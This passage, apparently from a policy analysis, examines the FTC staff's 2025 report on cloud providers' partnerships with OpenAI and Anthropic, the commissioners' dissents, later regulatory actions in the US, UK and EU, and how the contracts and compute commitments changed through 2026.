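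Anthropic later warned investors of similar risks. Forlini reports that the company said in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about Anthropic in their competitive strategies. At least one of the developers therefore considered these risks plausible enough to disclose, but companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic may not have experienced either.

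The report offers less evidence for its warning about engineers. One respondent wrote that there were "only a few groups in the world" who understood the methodology for training large language models, and staff asked whether the partnerships might concentrate this talent in a few companies. Their main examples were deals in 2024 with other developers. Inflection's chief executive went to run Microsoft AI, the former head of Character.AI became one of three leaders of Google's Gemini work, and Adept's chief executive took over an Amazon AI unit. These deals show that the cloud providers wanted such people, but none of them came from the three partnerships in the study. Amazon's investment in Anthropic might even discourage it from hiring away Anthropic's engineers, since losing them could reduce the value of Amazon's stake.

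### Khan's wording and the partial dissents

All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, but they disagreed about what it had shown. When the study began, FTC chair Lina Khan wrote that it would shed light on "whether" the partnerships risked undermining fair competition, as the FTC recalled in its blog post. In the press release issued with the report a year later, Khan said it shed light on "how" they "can create lock-in", keep essential resources from start-ups and expose confidential information. Staff had not settled the earlier question, although Khan's "how" suggests they had, even with the qualifier "can". They wrote that the partnerships "could affect" access to inputs, and said that analysing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope.

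Ferguson and Holyoak, who joined each other's statements, supported publication because the company documents added to public knowledge. They objected to Section 5, "Areas to Watch", which contains the warnings about inputs, switching costs and information. Ferguson advised readers to "skip Section 5 of the Report, or read it with tremendous skepticism". He accepted that a fast-moving industry might have called for a quick study, but he argued that studying five companies for less than a year could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future or even about the partnerships themselves. He cited staff's own hedges as an admission of this.

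He wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and that the FTC must make sure those companies do not control AI developers to weaken that challenge. He also feared that hasty regulation could stifle AI or drive it abroad.

His objection is strongest against the warning about inputs, which concerns start-ups and smaller cloud companies, because staff sent orders to neither group. Five companies' files can show that chips were scarce, but not where a rejected customer went next or what it paid. The objection is much weaker against the warning about switching costs, because staff had the contracts for all three partnerships and did not need a wider sample to explain how a spending commitment or an exclusivity clause restricts the developer that signed it. Staff could be wrong about how much a restriction matters, as the "move to azure"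 example suggests, but studying more companies would not have corrected that mistake.

Staff's hedges support Ferguson's objection less than he supposed, because saying only that something could happen doesn't amount to the broad conclusion he wanted to rule out. But the hedges also make the warnings less informative. Staff didn't say how likely each outcome was or which one deserved attention first, and almost any later event would be compatible with "could". A reader who took Ferguson's advice to skip the section would also miss evidence, including the internal complaints about hoarding and about start-ups that a provider couldn't serve.

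Staff wanted to inform the agency "now, and not years after the fact". That is a good reason to publish early warnings about lock-in, because a regulator can do less once a developer has built its software around one provider's chips and signed a ten-year contract. But a warning from an agency that can sue may also discourage investments that developers need, and Khan's wording shows how quickly the qualifications can be dropped. Staff could have reduced this risk by stating what evidence would confirm or rule out each warning. The FTC did a little of this in its blog post, where it asked what effects egress fees and committed spending have, and whether providers steer customers towards their own models.

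Holyoak also raised a concern about speech. Companies can use generative AI behind the scenes to moderate content, and some of the companies had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop or deploy it. She suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between such companies include terms or design requirements that restrict what consumers can say or see. She cited no such clause in the three partnerships. Her suggestion concerns a possible future harm that the study's documents had not established, much like the areas to watch that she voted against including.

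## Reception, regulators and rewritten contracts, 2025 to 2026

The FTC published the staff report on the last full day of Khan's term as chair, so its first readers were also guessing what her Republican successors would do with it. The harshest criticism came from Steidler's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, written for the Lexington Institute, a think tank. Steidler argued that the FTC had spent a year looking for harm to AI competition and "found nothing", and likened Khan to a prosecutor who publicises an indictment and buries the acquittal. Steidler cited two signs of healthy competition: Google's push to reach 500 million users of its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025, and the $178 billion that US companies raised in venture funding in 2024.

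But the study never assessed whether anyone had broken the law, so it can't show that the companies complied with it. The word "nothing" also leaves out documents such as one provider's plan to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Steidler's evidence of competition is weaker than it looks. Google's success with Gemini does not show whether a start-up can rent chips. Large funding totals for AI developers are compatible with the dependence that worried staff, because some of the money comes from cloud providers.

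Lawyers focused more on what the FTC would do next. A week after publication, Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) called the report "a strong indicator" of how the agencies would view competition in AI. The law firm based this partly on the two dissenters, who rejected staff's warnings but also distrusted the largest technology companies. It conceded that staff's many caveats made the report a poor basis for a lawsuit. By August another firm was less sure. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) said the report's significance "remains uncertain" because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation and dominance appeared to be changing the FTC's priorities.

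Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to Google and Microsoft in April 2025 with questions about their partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. The senators warned that such deals could evade antitrust law.

### The FTC's investigation of Microsoft

Ferguson became FTC chair in early 2025 and kept open a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft. The staff report did not prompt the investigation. Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025) report in *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* that the FTC had already sent Microsoft a civil investigative demand, an order similar to a subpoena, in late 2024. Khan signed the demand after staff had spent more than a year informally interviewing Microsoft's competitors and business partners.

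The investigation covers several things the study did not. The FTC demanded data from Microsoft on its AI work going back to 2016, including the cost of training models, whereas the study's request for internal papers on competition went back only to 2022. The FTC also asked about Microsoft's shortage of data centre capacity and whether profits from its other businesses give it an edge over other AI companies. It has also questioned competitors, as Ferguson's criticism of the study implied it should before drawing broad conclusions. According to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), at least half a dozen companies received demands in early 2026.

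Most of the FTC's questions to Microsoft concern software licences. Customers complain that changes Microsoft made in 2019 raised the cost of running Windows software on clouds other than Azure. The FTC is also asking whether Microsoft bundles AI and security products with Windows and Office in ways that shut out competitors. Feiner, in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*, adds that the FTC has demanded information from competitors about what it costs to enter Microsoft's markets and how companies compete for AI customers against such bundles.

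The investigation examines the OpenAI deal. About a third of the questions in the 2024 demand were about AI. According to Nylen and colleagues, behind them were concerns that Microsoft cut back its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI, removing a potential competitor, and that the companies structured the deal as a partnership to avoid a merger review.

The concern about abandoned projects is almost the reverse of the study's worry that providers would use their partners' secrets to build better competing models. Both could be true at different times, but evidence for one would not prove the other. For example, a cancelled Microsoft model from 2023 would not show that OpenAI's training methods had reached Microsoft's engineers. The staff report's account of executives who saw no sense in "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI fits the investigators' theory better, although staff did not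 name the executives' company.

By mid-2026, when Feiner wrote, the FTC had filed no complaint. Staff still had to decide whether to recommend one, and the two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, would then vote. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told Feiner that this sort of information gathering usually comes early in an investigation. The commission could also drop the case quietly, with no commissioner from the other party to object. Microsoft said it was cooperating and that its practices "promote competition". In September, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on a separate FTC inquiry into the potential dangers of AI developers' technology.

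### Britain and the European Union

Britain's CMA closed its case on Microsoft and OpenAI on 5 March 2025. It concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control of OpenAI's policy, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA warned that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. As in both Anthropic cases, it did not assess harm to competition.

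The CMA is currently looking at Microsoft's business software and worries that customers find it too difficult to switch to other services (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). It could give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the regulator to set rules for how the company behaves (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog*).

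The European Union has come closer to regulating the clouds themselves. Its Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. On 25 June 2026, after a seven-month inquiry, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers even though neither meets the Act's usual numerical thresholds. The decision was not yet final, despite headlines such as The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). On 4 December 2026, Hale (2026) still wrote in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change* that the two "could become" gatekeepers. If the Commission designates them, they will have six months to comply.

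The European Commission has preliminarily concluded that AWS and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, for reasons that resemble some of the FTC staff's warnings. It cited lock-in and high switching costs, according to *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site TMTPost. It also found that a cloud provider's AI tools and partners have become decisive when businesses choose a cloud. This suggests that a partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic can also strengthen a provider's hold on ordinary customers.

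Gatekeeper status could also restrict one of the information-sharing routes FTC staff described. The Act bars gatekeepers from using non-public data that business users generate on their platforms to compete with those users. If the rule covers developers that sell models through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, neither provider could use those developers' sales figures to plan a competing model. The rule would probably do less to restrict what a provider learns as an investor or from engineers who work inside a partner's teams, because that information doesn't come from the partner's use of the platform. The gatekeeper inquiry did not cover Google's cloud.

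### How OpenAI's exclusivity ended

The companies rewrote their contracts faster than regulators could examine them. Four days after the staff report appeared, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal. OpenAI now had to offer Microsoft the business before going to another supplier. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation and promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but OpenAI's API remained exclusive to Azure.

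That restriction became a problem in February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI also expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years, index.vn reports. In an April memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership "limits enterprise reach".

Later that month Microsoft and OpenAI changed the agreement again. OpenAI can now serve all its products on any cloud, according to its *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*. They still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Before the staff report, one provider had asked to receive models at the same time as the developer's own customers. Microsoft now gets models before other clouds do, though the value of this head start depends on whether it lasts days or months. The Next Web's *Microsoft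 drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total.

The amended agreement made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products non-exclusive and set it to run until 2032. OpenAI can now license the same technology to Amazon or anyone else, but the change does not reduce what Microsoft may use. A contract can therefore restrict a developer much less without giving the developer any more privacy.

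The October 2025 agreement reveals more about information sharing than anything the companies had published before. It gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's "research IP", meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models. Those rights were to last until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. The partners thus confirmed the kind of access that FTC staff had described without saying which companies had it, although the agreement does not show which methods Microsoft received or what its engineers did with them.

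### Anthropic's third cloud investor

In November 2025 Microsoft became the third cloud provider to back Anthropic, agreeing to invest up to $5 billion. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A year later Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft was $44.9 billion, Sean reports, citing the amended prospectus.

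| Partnership | January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion invested or promised; exclusive cloud provider; exclusive licence | 27% stake; $250 billion more in Azure spending; other clouds allowed; non-exclusive licence to 2032 |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion invested or promised; $4 billion in cloud spending; other clouds allowed | Up to $25 billion more in investment; at least $110.0 billion in cloud spending; other clouds allowed |
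| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion invested or promised; $3 billion in cloud spending; other clouds allowed | Up to $40 billion more in investment; at least $121.3 billion in cloud spending; other clouds allowed |
| Amazon–OpenAI | No investment | Up to $50 billion in investment; $138 billion in cloud spending |
| Microsoft–Anthropic | No investment | Up to $5 billion in investment; at least $44.9 billion in cloud spending |

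Amazon and Microsoft have now each agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Microsoft has a much larger stake in OpenAI. Its $5 billion investment in Anthropic would buy about 1.3% of the company at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. If $100 of profit moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, Microsoft would gain $27 and lose about $1.30. It therefore still has a reason to favour OpenAI when chips are scarce.

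Amazon has a stronger reason to want Anthropic to do well. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon recorded more income from its Anthropic investment than from its whole advertising business. Copying Anthropic's best ideas could win Amazon some customers but reduce the value of that investment.

### Larger commitments and mutual dependence

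OpenAI depends less on Microsoft than it did, but most of its computing contracts by value are with three suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion, a figure that counts some optional spending in full. Microsoft has $250 billion of that, about a third. Oracle has about $300 billion and Amazon $138 billion, which brings the three suppliers' share to roughly 94%. It is unclear how easily OpenAI could leave any of them, because most of these contracts have no publicly known cancellation terms.

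Anthropic's terms are better known because it has filed to go public. AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion in contracts, $441.7 billion of which Anthropic cannot ordinarily cancel. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $276.2 billion, about 41% of AIStockWire's total. Much of the rest goes to companies outside the FTC's study.

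Anthropic's new commitment to Amazon averages $11 billion a year, compared with $0.8 billion under the 2023 deal. Its commitment to Google averages about $18 billion a year if Anthropic spreads the spending evenly from late 2026 to July 2033. Together, they equal nearly three quarters of Anthropic's annual computing spending at its third-quarter 2026 rate. If its needs stopped growing, Anthropic could move only about a quarter of its computing to other suppliers without paying for capacity it didn't use.

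Two facts make this less severe. Anthropic's needs have been growing very quickly, and if they double again, the same commitments will take up less than 40% of its spending. As Sean notes, it also pays only as the providers deliver the capacity, so it would not pay for a late data centre while waiting for it. But a fall in demand would hurt. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, less than half of what it owes the three cloud providers over the life of the contracts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a thriving business and therefore treats these commitments as the main qualification to that picture.

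Unlike circular spending, some of the new finance involves no cash at the start, because the supplier lends Anthropic the payment itself. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo found that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion.

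The providers depend on the developers too. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in AIStockWire's count, so a provider that loses either would struggle to find another customer of that size. This gives the two developers bargaining power they lacked in 2023 and probably helps explain why Microsoft agreed to give up exclusivity. Smaller developers lack this power. If these contracts take up most of the new data centres, start-ups will compete for what is left, as staff feared, even if no provider deliberately favours its partners.

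### More partners and more recipients

Each new partner may also receive sensitive information. In January 2025, none of the cloud providers in the FTC's study had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so staff had little reason to consider what information might pass between the two developers through a shared partner.

Suppose Anthropic tells Microsoft in spring that it will need far more servers than usual by autumn, with extra memory. Microsoft needs to know this to order the equipment. If the same planners also work with OpenAI, they could reveal to it, even by accident, that a competitor is preparing a much larger model. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke problem, because information travels between competitors through a company that deals with both. There is no public evidence that this has happened here, and separate teams at Microsoft could prevent it.

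Having several suppliers could also protect a developer. A developer that can take its business elsewhere can more easily refuse intrusive terms, and a provider that runs only some of the developer's work sees only part of its plans. Which effect is stronger depends on the contracts.

Those contracts give the providers new reasons to ask for information. Google needs some figures to know whether Anthropic has met its revenue targets, and so does Amazon, whose funding depends partly on computing capacity. Once Anthropic is listed, it must publish its revenue every quarter, so its partners will gain less from knowing those totals. Weekly sales, customer lists and training methods would remain private.

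Anthropic's prospectus came with 33 exhibits, including an investors' rights agreement and financing contracts with Amazon and Google. According to Rijo, Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including Google's revenue targets and the capacity figures in Amazon's agreement. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the amended prospectus with its partners' filings from that year and found that only four of eighteen relationships appeared by name in both. Akamai, a cloud company, disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but the prospectus does not name Akamai.

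Researchers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, gathered more than 13,000 public documents and used a language model to extract relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Their data can help identify circular financing and suppliers that many companies depend on. They caution that public documents leave out private deals, and news articles and press releases are unlikely to reveal which of a provider's employees can read what a developer sends it.
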